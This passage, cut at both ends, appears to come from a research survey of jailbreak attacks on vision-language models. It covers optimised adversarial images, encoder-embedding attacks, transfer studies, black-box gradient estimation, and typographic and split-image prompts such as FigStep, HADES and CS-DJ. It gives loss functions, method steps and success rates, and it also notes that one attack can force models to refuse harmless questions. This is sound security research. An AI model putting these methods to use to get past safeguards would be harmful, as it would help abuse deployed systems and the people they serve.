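| Optimised image, ε = 32 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimised image, ε = 64 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

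The model's compliance with requests for identity attacks, which abuse people for belonging to a group, rose from 26.2 to 78.5 per cent. This category was the closest to the 66 sentences. Compliance also rose for disinformation and violence, although none of the sentences concerned them. The model was not well protected to begin with, since it complied with about half the requests in those two categories when given an ordinary picture.

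The continuity argument doesn't explain this result, because the attackers had not fixed the opening of any answer. Qi and colleagues compare their method to *prompt tuning*, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising a prompt on a few examples without changing the weights. Here the image is the prompt, and the 66 sentences are examples of an unrestrained model's output.

Stronger safety training helped but did not stop the attack. Qi and colleagues tested three models with 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 35 to 67 per cent on MiniGPT-4, and from 9 to 52 per cent on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse.

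For the text version of the attack, Qi and colleagues replaced the 32 visual tokens with 32 text tokens and minimised the same loss. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and gave weaker results in every category. On violence and crime, it did worse than an ordinary picture. But they used AutoPrompt, which is much weaker than GCG, and warned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

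### Making one image work for more requests

Later researchers found Qi and colleagues' method less universal than it had seemed. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, repeated it on a smaller version of MiniGPT-4 with requests in 13 categories. The model complied with 37 per cent of requests without an attack and 44 per cent when they optimised a separate image for each category. When they used a single image, optimised on text about illegal activity, for all 13 categories, it complied with 35 per cent, less than with no attack. The model sometimes wrote about the topic of the text used to optimise the image instead of answering the question.

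Ying and colleagues' own attack, BAP, therefore optimises the image on sentences that express general agreement or rule out refusing, without mentioning any harmful subject. A separate language model then analyses each failed answer to work out what went wrong and rewrites the request, while the image stays the same.

BAP averaged 68 per cent on the same model. This average understates the difference, because even without an attack the model answered more than 80 per cent of requests in five of the categories, including legal and financial advice. In the other eight, the average success rate was 5 per cent without an attack, 16 per cent with Qi and colleagues' method and 53 per cent with BAP. Removing either the optimised image or the rewriting lowered BAP's success rate. Some of the gain may come from having several attempts at each request.

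BAP optimises the image and the text one after the other. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes another white-box attack that optimises both together to get a pair that works for many different requests.

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to teacher forcing. In a toxic sentence of 20 tokens, the model is given the earlier tokens before it predicts each of the last 19. The loss therefore mostly rewards the image for helping the model continue a toxic sentence rather than start one.

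To test this, they gave LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP ordinary images and the beginnings of sentences. The models continued the most toxic beginnings harmfully about 20 per cent of the time, and the harmless ones almost never. Toxic text can therefore produce some harmful continuations without an adversarial image, but such an image would still have to make the models respond harmfully in the other 80 per cent of cases.

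Kim and colleagues' alternative pairs harmless text with harmful targets. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the tokens of a harmless sentence and h₁, h₂ and so on are harmful words, the new loss is

L(δ) = −∑ log p(hᵢ | x + δ, b₁ … bᵢ₋₁)

At every position the model has read only harmless words, so the image alone has to make it switch to harmful text. The program uses this loss for a small share of the training steps. It uses the older loss for the rest, so that the model keeps producing harmful text after the switch.

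The results fit their diagnosis. They used GPT-4o as a judge and counted only answers that got its highest score for harm. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in mostly polite language, LLaVA-1.5 gave such answers 9 per cent of the time with an ordinary image, 16 per cent with the older loss and 48 per cent with the mixture. On prompts that were already toxic, the figures were 28, 53 and 59 per cent, so the new loss added little when the prompt already gave the model toxic text to continue.

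The results from other judges in the same study are harder to interpret. On AdvBench with InstructBLIP, a classifier that detects abusive language flagged 5 per cent of answers with the older loss and 44 per cent with the mixture. The program had optimised the image to make the model produce abusive words, so some of these answers may be rude without being useful to a criminal. InstructBLIP's answers also became less fluent as the share of the new loss grew.

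The criticism applies less to attacks whose target is an agreeable opening, because the first token of such a target has no compliant text before it, so the image has to turn a refusal into agreement there. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the exact target tokens with a loss based on meaning. It argues that requiring particular tokens makes the loss uneven and hard to minimise.

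### Controlling the whole reply

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to make a model give a chosen reply word for word. Ordinary PGD failed to do this on LLaVA. They suggest it failed because small errors build up from step to step and because the projection abruptly cuts off pixel values at the edge of the budget.

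Their attack, VMA, avoids the projection by writing each pixel value as

x′ = lower + σ(z) · (upper − lower)

The limits *lower* and *upper* are the smallest and largest values the budget allows, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The program adjusts z, which can be any number. For the pixel that started at 120 with a budget of 8, z = 0 gives 120, and a very large z gives almost 128. The program doesn't need to cut off any values because the pixel always stays within the budget.

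VMA also uses momentum, which means it follows a running average of recent gradients rather than only the latest one. It also adapts the step size for each pixel value.

Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Plain PGD succeeded 71 per cent of the time and took 104 steps on average. The S-shaped function alone raised the success rate to 79 per cent and reduced the average to 71 steps. Momentum alone made a larger difference, with 88 per cent success in 45 steps. With both changes, PGD succeeded 96 per cent of the time in 26 steps.

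Across four open models from 2023 and 2024, VMA made the model produce the exact target output about 90 per cent of the time. It also worked as a jailbreak when the target was only the opening of an answer. When changes to each pixel value were limited to 4 out of 255, too small for most viewers to notice, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 2 to 99 per cent on Qwen2-VL, from 1 to nearly 100 per cent on Phi-3 and from 1 to 88 per cent on DeepSeek-VL. Each run of the algorithm optimises one image for one prompt and one target, so these rates don't show whether one image would work for many requests.

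Attackers can also use the same objective to cause behaviour that safety training does not forbid. With the same small budget, VMA made the models refuse harmless questions 88 to 97 per cent of the time. It could also suppress the token that ends a reply, so that a model kept writing until it reached 10,000 tokens. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time and made replies take at least 200 times as long.

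The objective is less suited to stealing secrets, because the attacker has to write the target text in advance and doesn't know the secret. They can only force the opening words of the response and hope that the model continues with the private text.

Wang and colleagues report that longer targets are harder to force and that VMA transfers poorly between architectures. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) likewise finds no reliable transfer from white-box image attacks to black-box models.

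It is unclear how well VMA would work on newer models. Arokiaraj and colleagues allowed a budget four times as large on Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL, and still failed on most of their images. The newer model may be more robust, or their search may have been weaker, since its first stage optimised the image against the vision encoder with no prompt, whereas VMA works through the whole model from the start. As with the early text searches on Vicuna, a failed attack doesn't show that no successful image exists.

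### Using images to find text attacks

An optimised image can also help attack a text-only language model. Niu and colleagues attached a vision encoder and a connector to Llama-2-7B-Chat without changing its weights, and optimised an image on the resulting VLM. They then replaced each visual token with words whose embeddings were close to it, which gave them strings of words to try on the original model.

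The method replaces a slow search over words with a fast search over pixels, then translates the result into words. For one category of harmful request, it took 0.37 hours and GCG took 11.2. On new requests, its success rate was higher than GCG's in six of nine categories and lower in one, hate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the method produces several strings to try and GCG produces only one.

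Surprisingly, the attack still works after translation into words, even though a visual token need not be close to the embedding of any word. Niu and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder, which learned to match images with captions, keeps the visual tokens close to real words. They also tried PEZ, which optimises embeddings without an image and then converts them into words, but it failed in every category.

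## Attacks prepared without the target's weights

An attacker who can't compute gradients through a commercial VLM can still craft an adversarial image using a public copy of its vision encoder, a different VLM, or the target's own outputs.

### Attacking the vision encoder alone

Let E be the encoder, x the picture the attacker starts with and t a target picture. The attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

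‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

When the allowed change to an image x is small, the altered image still looks like x to a person, but the encoder turns it into nearly the same vectors as a target image t. The attacker computes gradients only through the encoder, so the attack doesn't require a prompt, target text or the language model backbone.

This attack can work against a private backbone because the backbone receives only visual tokens, not pixels. If E(x + δ) equals E(t), then W · E(x + δ) equals W · E(t), so the backbone receives the same visual tokens for both pictures and responds to the altered picture exactly as it would to t, whatever its weights are. A company that keeps its backbone secret but uses a public encoder unchanged is vulnerable to this attack.

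The attacker has to know which encoder the company uses and match the vectors that the connector reads. If the company has retrained the encoder, the public copy is only an approximation. Some recent models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no separate vision encoder.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) used this objective to split a harmful request into two parts. The user types a vague question, harmless by itself, about how to make the thing in the picture, and the image supplies the forbidden subject. Safety training on text taught the backbone to refuse requests that name such a subject in words, but here only the image conveys it.

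They tried four kinds of target: the subject's name passed through CLIP's text encoder, a picture of the written name, a picture of the object, and a picture containing both. Three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. With pictures as targets, the attack succeeded 85 to 87 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 60 to 63 per cent on LLaMA-Adapter V2. With text as the target, it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on either model.

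LLaMA-Adapter V2 understands images less well, so its lower rate doesn't mean it is safer. Both models are open, so the experiment only simulated an attack on a private backbone.

The optimisation disguises the picture but probably does not cause the jailbreak. The altered picture only imitates the target image, so the target image itself should work at least as well, and a malicious user could upload that instead. Disguise is more useful to a third party, and Shayegani and colleagues also used the method to hide instructions in ordinary-looking images.

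### The gap between images and text

CLIP's training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings, but image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions, a separation called the *modality gap*. Shayegani and colleagues suspected that the text targets failed because an image optimised towards a text embedding ends up far from the embeddings of real images, so the VLM can't interpret it.

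Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested how much an image's position relative to the gap matters. They computed the average embedding of ordinary images and the average embedding of texts, and took ĝ as the direction from the first average to the second. With e for the embedding of the altered image and e\* for that of the target text, both of length 1, their attack maximises

e · e\* + λ (e\* − e) · ĝ

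The first term pulls the image towards the target text. The second, weighted by λ, keeps it on the image side of the gap. Because e\* and ĝ are fixed, this is equivalent to maximising e · (e\* − λĝ). In effect, the attacker shifts the text target back towards the images.

Sawai and Zhou altered 350 photographs so that two small captioning models would name a randomly chosen object. They counted a success if the object was among the ten closest matches to the caption, out of 1,000 classes. These are the percentages that succeeded:

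| Version of the attack | Captioner 1 | Captioner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims straight at the text | 44 | 56 |
| Stays on the image side | 57 | 65 |
| Uses a random direction instead of ĝ | 37 | 49 |

Each figure comes from the stopping point at which that version did best, so the figures overstate how well all three work. All three versions almost always fooled a classifier that compares embeddings. Moving an embedding close to the target is therefore not enough to control a model that writes text from it.

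These results support only part of Shayegani and colleagues' explanation. Image targets work better, but text targets still succeeded about half the time. Text targets may have done so much better here than on LLaVA because the captioners take as input the same vector that the attack changes, and they only had to name an object.

Unfamiliar embeddings can't be the whole explanation either. Sawai and Zhou also tested a captioner trained on text embeddings, so the text side should not have been unfamiliar to it. The attack still worked better from the image side, by 72 to 57 per cent. They did not test whether any model would answer a harmful request.

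### Encoder attacks on newer models

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked the encoders of four open VLMs from 2024 and 2025. They paired 1,000 photographs at random with target photographs and altered each one to match its target's embedding. They then asked the VLM for a one-sentence description, and a separate language model judged whether the description fitted the target. In an untargeted version, they pushed the embedding as far as possible from the original and counted any change in the description's meaning as a success.

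The budgets here are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13 out of 255 and 0.20 is 51 out of 255.

| Model | Encoder's share of weights | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41% | 46% | over 99% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26% | 30% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9% | 25% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2% | 2% | 93% |

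Making a model misdescribe a picture is much easier than choosing what it will say. Random pairs are hard cases, since the attack may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp, but the 2 per cent result on Phi-3.5-Vision still shows that access to the encoder doesn't guarantee control of the answer. The argument that identical vectors produce identical answers is of little use to an attacker who can't match the target's vectors closely.

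On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues used the attack to produce an altered image in about 100 seconds, while optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and failed. They tested whether the attack caused false descriptions, not whether it affected refusals, and left transfer between models for later work.

### Early signs of transfer

An attacker who has no part of the target has to build the image on a different model, called the *surrogate*. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the images they had optimised on insulting sentences. They tried each image on all three of their models with the same 1,225 text openings. These are the percentages of toxic outputs, with the results on the surrogate itself in bold:

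| Image built on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | **67.2** | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | **61.3** | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | **52.3** |

Every image raised toxicity on every model, but usually by much less on other models than on its surrogate, the model used to craft it. The increases on other models ranged from 9 to 23 percentage points. The largest occurred when an image made on MiniGPT-4 was used on InstructBLIP, which has the same backbone and type of encoder. On this version of LLaVA, whose backbone had the strongest safety training, images made on other models raised toxicity to only about 20 per cent.

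These figures are best cases, because Qi and colleagues made four images on each surrogate and report the strongest result for each pair of models. The figures also measure toxic language, and a model that continues a rude sentence in the same tone will not necessarily help with a crime.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection built with one recipe but different encoders, backbones and training data. The researchers added 18 of their own with newer backbones, such as Llama 3 and Gemma. They could then compare models that differed in a single component.

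They optimised each image with the likelihood objective, using sets of 416 to about 48,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and how useful the model's answers to new requests were. The percentages below are these ratings, not attack success rates.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was built for within 500 steps, whether or not the backbone had received safety training, but none worked on any other model. Transfer failed even when the two models shared an encoder or a backbone, and changing the requests or starting from a photograph instead of noise made no difference.

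Attacks on text models and image classifiers often transfer better when attackers optimise them on several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised images against three groups, each with eight VLMs. Every image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so the extra models hardly constrained the search.

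They then tested transfer where it should be easy, between four models with the same encoder, the same Vicuna backbone and a connector that started from the same random weights. One model was trained on the LLaVA set, and the other three on the LLaVA set plus additional data. An image built on the first model raised the ratings of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first model.

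Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. The researchers crafted an image using a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later versions. On the version trained for three passes, the rating was about 40 per cent, not far above the roughly 30 per cent without an attack.

A small difference in training stopped adversarial images from transferring between models. Some developers train the connector and the backbone together from the start, while others, including LLaVA's, first train the connector with the backbone frozen. An image built on a model trained in one stage had no effect on an otherwise identical model trained in two, even though both had started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes images to the backbone.

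Finally, they attacked groups of models that differed from the target in only one detail of training. Transfer improved as the group grew from one model to two to eight, and with eight the transferred attack was nearly as strong as a direct one. The two-stage model was again the exception and resisted images built on all eight others. An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial model, though someone attacking a lightly modified open model might.

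These results seem to conflict with the encoder attacks, where sharing an encoder is enough. The difference probably arises because an encoder attack copies the vectors of a real picture, which every connector is trained to turn into something its backbone can use. An image optimised through a whole model can instead produce any vectors that work against that particular combination of connector and backbone, and another connector may turn the same vectors into something harmless.

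Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a related explanation. An image can be varied in far more ways than a short text suffix like GCG's, so the search can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding anything that all models share. They propose that restrictions on the image might be necessary for transfer, and they stress that their failures do not prove transferable images impossible.

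Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed an earlier result by Niu, Ren and colleagues, who reported in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) that their image jailbreaks transferred to several open models. Niu's team counted any answer that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count, and they did not report success rates for the same requests without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published requests without an image, it wrote almost the same answer as the published one.

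### An explanation based on representations

Small changes to a picture can fool several image classifiers at once, and GCG's suffixes can work on several language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that image jailbreaks don't transfer in the same way because they act on internal vectors that are private to each model. They call these vectors the model's *representation space*, and the input that all models receive the *data space*. They argue that attacks made in the data space can transfer, but attacks made in the representation space don't transfer unless the models' internal vectors line up.

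The argument starts with a simple model that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two models can compute the same function with different internal vectors. Suppose the first model outputs wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for input x and w is its weight vector. If Q is an invertible matrix, a second model with internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw gives the same output for every x, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. An attack that changes x therefore transfers perfectly from one model to the other.

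Suppose the attacker adds a vector d directly to the internal vector. The first model's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd). For example, if w = (1, 0), d = (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, then the first model's output changes by 1, but the second's doesn't change because Qd = (0, 1).

Real models have thousands of dimensions, where a random rotation almost always sends d in an irrelevant direction. If d is the best attack on the first model and H is the number of dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is roughly

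√(2 / πH)

For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2 per cent, and half the time the effect goes the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers, each about 95 per cent accurate, that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones. Changes to the vectors inside the network worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others, and then only at the first layer, where the networks had not yet diverged much. Attacking more classifiers at once didn't help these changes work on new ones.

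Language models gave a similar result. The researchers optimised 80 free vectors placed before the user's request, much like visual tokens. These mostly failed on independently trained models but transferred between versions of one Llama 3 model that had been fine-tuned differently. The internal vectors of those versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

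For VLMs, they used GCG to build text suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time, then tested the suffixes on 14 others without an image. Success rates on the other models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when the backbone was the same. Text attacks can therefore transfer, though far from reliably, within a family of models where image attacks had failed to.

They also compared the visual tokens that different VLMs produced for the same pictures, and found that no two models produced similar ones. In models that shared a backbone, the vectors had become similar again by its last layer. When the researchers optimised the visual tokens directly, bypassing the encoder and connector, the attack transferred. This suggests, as the two-stage result did, that the connector is what prevents transfer. But an ordinary attacker can submit only pictures, not visual tokens.

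The account is weakest in treating images as representations. All VLMs receive the same pixels, as classifiers do, so by the paper's definition a change to the pixels is a data-space attack. The proof would then imply perfect transfer between two VLMs that computed the same function. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for a VLM, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal state. This is plausible for a language model with an encoder attached, but the proof doesn't establish it.

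A more cautious reading is that VLMs respond similarly to ordinary images but differently to the strange ones that an unrestricted search finds. This would explain the failures even though the models all take pixels as input.

Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, that their attacks with free vectors gave unstable results, and that their similarity measures may not predict transfer. They tested only VLMs with a separate encoder and connector. Rando and colleagues had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Meta's Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start, so a mismatch between connectors can't explain every failed transfer.

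### Optimising through repeated queries

An attacker can avoid the need for transfer by working on the target itself. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* does this by estimating the gradient. The program changes every pixel value slightly in a random direction Δ, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. With h for a small number, the estimate for pixel value i is

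gᵢ ≈ [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ)

If the loss is lower in one direction, the program moves the image that way and tries a new random direction.

Each comparison provides very little information when the image has many pixels. If all 150,528 values of a small colour image had equally strong effects, one such step would make, on average, about a six-hundredth of the progress of a step along the true gradient. The attack ran for 50,000 iterations, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues' white-box version, and took 10 to 55 hours per image, depending on the model and the set of requests.

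Human judges found that, on 100 requests from AdvBench, the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time on InstructBLIP, 73 per cent on LLaVA and 60 per cent on MiniGPT-4, all models from 2023. With no limit on the pixel changes, its results on MiniGPT-4 were within a few points of Qi and colleagues' in all four of their categories.

The attack needs more access than a typical chatbot gives. The attacker doesn't need the weights or gradients, but computing the loss requires the model's probabilities for text it did not generate, and a service that returns only the model's answer doesn't provide them.

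The paper also reports that adversarial images transfer strongly between models. With an image built on MiniGPT-4, 64 per cent of InstructBLIP's outputs were toxic, compared with 34 per cent without an attack. Between 61 and 62 per cent of LLaVA's outputs were toxic whether the image was built on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP or LLaVA itself, compared with 9 per cent without an attack.

Oddly, an image built for another model worked as well as one built for LLaVA. The loss also fluctuated during optimisation instead of falling steadily. The rates without an attack exactly match Qi and colleagues' published figures, which suggests that the researchers reused those figures instead of measuring again. If so, a difference in set-up could account for some of the increase. Without a control, such as random noise of the same size, these results are weak evidence of transfer.

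### An image that transfers from one surrogate

UltraBreak, the attack in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, poses a stronger challenge. It restricts the image as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. At each step, the program randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image, so a pattern that works only in one exact position is of no use. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine static.

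These restrictions make the image harder to optimise, so UltraBreak also relaxes the target. It averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the result with a mixture of the remaining target tokens. An answer can then lower the loss by starting with a word of similar meaning rather than the exact target token.

A single image built on Qwen2-VL-7B raised the average attack success rate across five other open VLMs from 2023 to 2025. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 6 per cent without an attack to 52 per cent. On two other sets of requests, it rose from 41 to 71 per cent and from 35 to 59 per cent.

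The image is only part of the attack, because UltraBreak also rewords each request to ask for an agreeable opening. The paper tested the rewording alone on four of the five models. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

| Target | No attack | Rewording only | Rewording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | under 1% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 30% |
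| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 21% | 91% | 93% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the rewording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, rewording alone had little effect, and the attack depended on the image. The image was prepared on a single surrogate but transferred to all three. Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL come from the same company as the surrogate, though from separate training runs, while GLM-4.1V belongs to an unrelated family.

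These rates overstate how useful the answers were. The average StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. Without an attack, all three models scored 0.02.

The paper attributes the poor transfer of earlier attacks mainly to the uneven loss that comes from demanding exact tokens, but in its experiments the restrictions on the image made more difference. Averaged over the four models in the table, the full attack succeeded on 58 per cent of requests. The rate was 40 per cent with the old loss and the restrictions, 30 per cent with the new loss and no restrictions, and 26 per cent with the rewording alone and no image.

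The restrictions also caused the images to develop shapes resembling letters, while unrestricted images had no visible structure. The researchers suggest that these shapes transfer because nearly all VLMs learn to read text in pictures. If so, the shapes rely on an ability the models share, which fits the view that VLMs differ mainly in how they respond to patterns no real picture contains.

UltraBreak therefore succeeds under different conditions from those Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and does not refute their result. Their attack put almost no restrictions on the image and required the model to produce exact tokens, and UltraBreak's tests confirm that such attacks transfer badly. Qi and colleagues' method, rebuilt on Qwen2-VL, had an average success rate of 5.6 per cent on AdvBench against the five other models, slightly lower than with no attack at all. But the broader suggestion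 that an attacker needs many near-copies of the target no longer holds. Nobody has yet reported running UltraBreak on the Prismatic models, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the method and how much from newer models that read text better.

The gains on commercial models were smaller. On a set of milder requests, the rate rose from 26 to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small models that their developers have since replaced. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the rewording for these models.

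An attacker may not need gradients to get a similar result. On one set of requests, the researchers tested a typographic prompt, which requires no optimisation but needs a new picture for each request. It averaged 67 per cent on the five open models, compared with 71 per cent for UltraBreak.

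## Requests written or implied in pictures

A typographic prompt, such as a harmful request written in an image, needs no gradients because it relies on the ability to read text in images, which developers want VLMs to have for tasks like reading scanned invoices. Pictures can also convey a request less directly by showing the object it concerns, containing only part of its wording, or depicting a situation from which the model infers what the user wants. Anyone who can upload a picture can try these attacks.

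These attacks work only if the model interprets the picture correctly. An attack can therefore fail because the model refuses the request or because it fails to recognize the request, and only a refusal is evidence of safety.

### Text drawn in an image

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) moved the harmful part of a request from the typed message into the image, as plain black text. The typed message was harmless by itself and asked the model to complete what the image showed. They tried 500 harmful questions five times each on six open VLMs from 2023. People read the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of the five attempts produced a prohibited answer. The average success rate was 44.8 per cent for typed questions and 82.5 per cent for FigStep.

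The gain varied widely between models. On MiniGPT-4 with a Llama-2-Chat backbone, the rate rose from 24 to 83 per cent, despite the backbone's safety training. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna already answered 83 per cent of the typed questions, so the attack added only two points. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8 to 87 per cent, but it started low mainly because it failed to understand questions that came without a picture.

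Gong and colleagues also tested whether the image mattered or only the wording. They used 50 questions and three models, and these are the percentages that succeeded:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Question drawn, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

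Moving a question into a picture did not help much by itself, and on LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM it succeeded less often than typing the question. FigStep's wording had some effect when typed, but the attack worked best when the harmful words were in the picture and the typed message set a completion task. Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations for jailbreaks fit this result. The task pushes the model to continue instead of refusing, and text in images was probably outside its safety training.

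To see why the models complied, Gong and colleagues compared the last-layer vectors for harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the vectors formed separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were drawn as images. The team infers that the models' text safety training did not extend to visual tokens. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they looked at a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences in the full space. CogVLM's vectors overlapped for typed questions too, so the overlap can't explain why drawing the text made such a difference in that model.

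### A related picture beside a neutral question

An attacker can also move only the key phrase into the picture. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote typed questions that referred to something in the image without naming it. The image showed a generated picture of the thing, its name drawn as text, or both. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 areas, and each question comes with all three kinds of image.

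In early observations, LLaVA-1.5 usually refused a harmful question shown with an unrelated photograph but often answered it when the photograph was related. In the full benchmark, however, drawn text raised the rate of harmful answers much more than generated pictures did. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 41 per cent of the original typed questions, 45 per cent with the generated picture, and 72 per cent with the phrase drawn as an image, whether or not the generated picture was included.

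The overall averages understate the effect because in five areas, including legal and health advice, the model answered at least 79 per cent of questions even when they were typed. In the other eight areas, it answered an average of 11 per cent of typed questions, 16 per cent with a generated picture, 55 per cent with the drawn phrase and 56 per cent with both. The generated pictures may have been too vague to identify the missing phrase.

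Pictures contributed more in HADES, an attack by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. HADES also draws the harmful phrase in the image. It then adds a generated picture that a language model has revised several times to make it more harmful. On open models it can also add an image optimised with gradients. The researchers tested 750 requests, with a trained classifier as the judge:

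| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase both typed and drawn | 66% | 31% | 34% | 2% |
| Phrase only drawn | 58% | 38% | 51% | 3% |
| Generated picture added | 79% | 65% | 72% | 15% |
| Optimised image added | 90% | 83% | – | – |

The paper's 90 per cent rate for LLaVA-1.5 therefore depends on white-box access. Without the optimised image, the rate was 79 per cent.

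In HADES, the generated picture raised the success rate on all four models, whereas in MM-SafetyBench adding a generated picture to the drawn phrase made almost no difference. Repeated revision of the picture probably explains part of this gap, since HADES succeeded more often with each round. Li and colleagues also suggest that the picture helped with models that had misread the drawn words.

Some of the effect may come from including any image at all. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26 per cent of the requests when they were sent without an image and 54 per cent when they were sent with a blank one. GPT-4V showed no such increase.

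Removing the phrase from the typed message lowered the rate on LLaVA-1.5, which read drawn text poorly, and raised it on Gemini Pro Vision, which read such text well. Li and colleagues concluded that HADES would become more effective as models got better at reading. Models now read much better, so that prediction can be checked against newer results.

### A request in pieces

An attacker can divide a harmful phrase among several images instead of drawing it in one. Gong and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o with 50 questions. On GPT-4V, the success rate was 18 per cent for typed questions, 34 per cent for ordinary FigStep and 70 per cent for the divided version. On GPT-4o, the corresponding rates were 28, 48 and 62 per cent. A more recent attack, *MIDAS* (2026), splits individual harmful words across several images, so the meaning appears only when the model combines the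 fragments.

In *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) present CS-DJ, an attack that splits a request by meaning into smaller questions, draws each one as a panel, and places the panels among unrelated photographs. They tested it on four commercial models from 2023 and 2024, using Li and colleagues' requests. CS-DJ succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 42 per cent on GPT-4o to 64 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Flash. HADES averaged 10 per cent on the same models. CS-DJ's average rose to 74 per cent when a request counted as a success if any of six attempts worked.

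They explain the result with a "distraction hypothesis", which holds that a complicated image gives the model more to process and weakens its ability to notice harm. They tested this on GPT-4o by changing what accompanied the panels:

| Content of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole request | 3% |
| Request in parts | 19% |
| Parts with random noise | 20% |
| Parts with one photograph repeated | 25% |
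| Parts with similar photographs | 33% |
| Parts with contrasting photographs | 44% |

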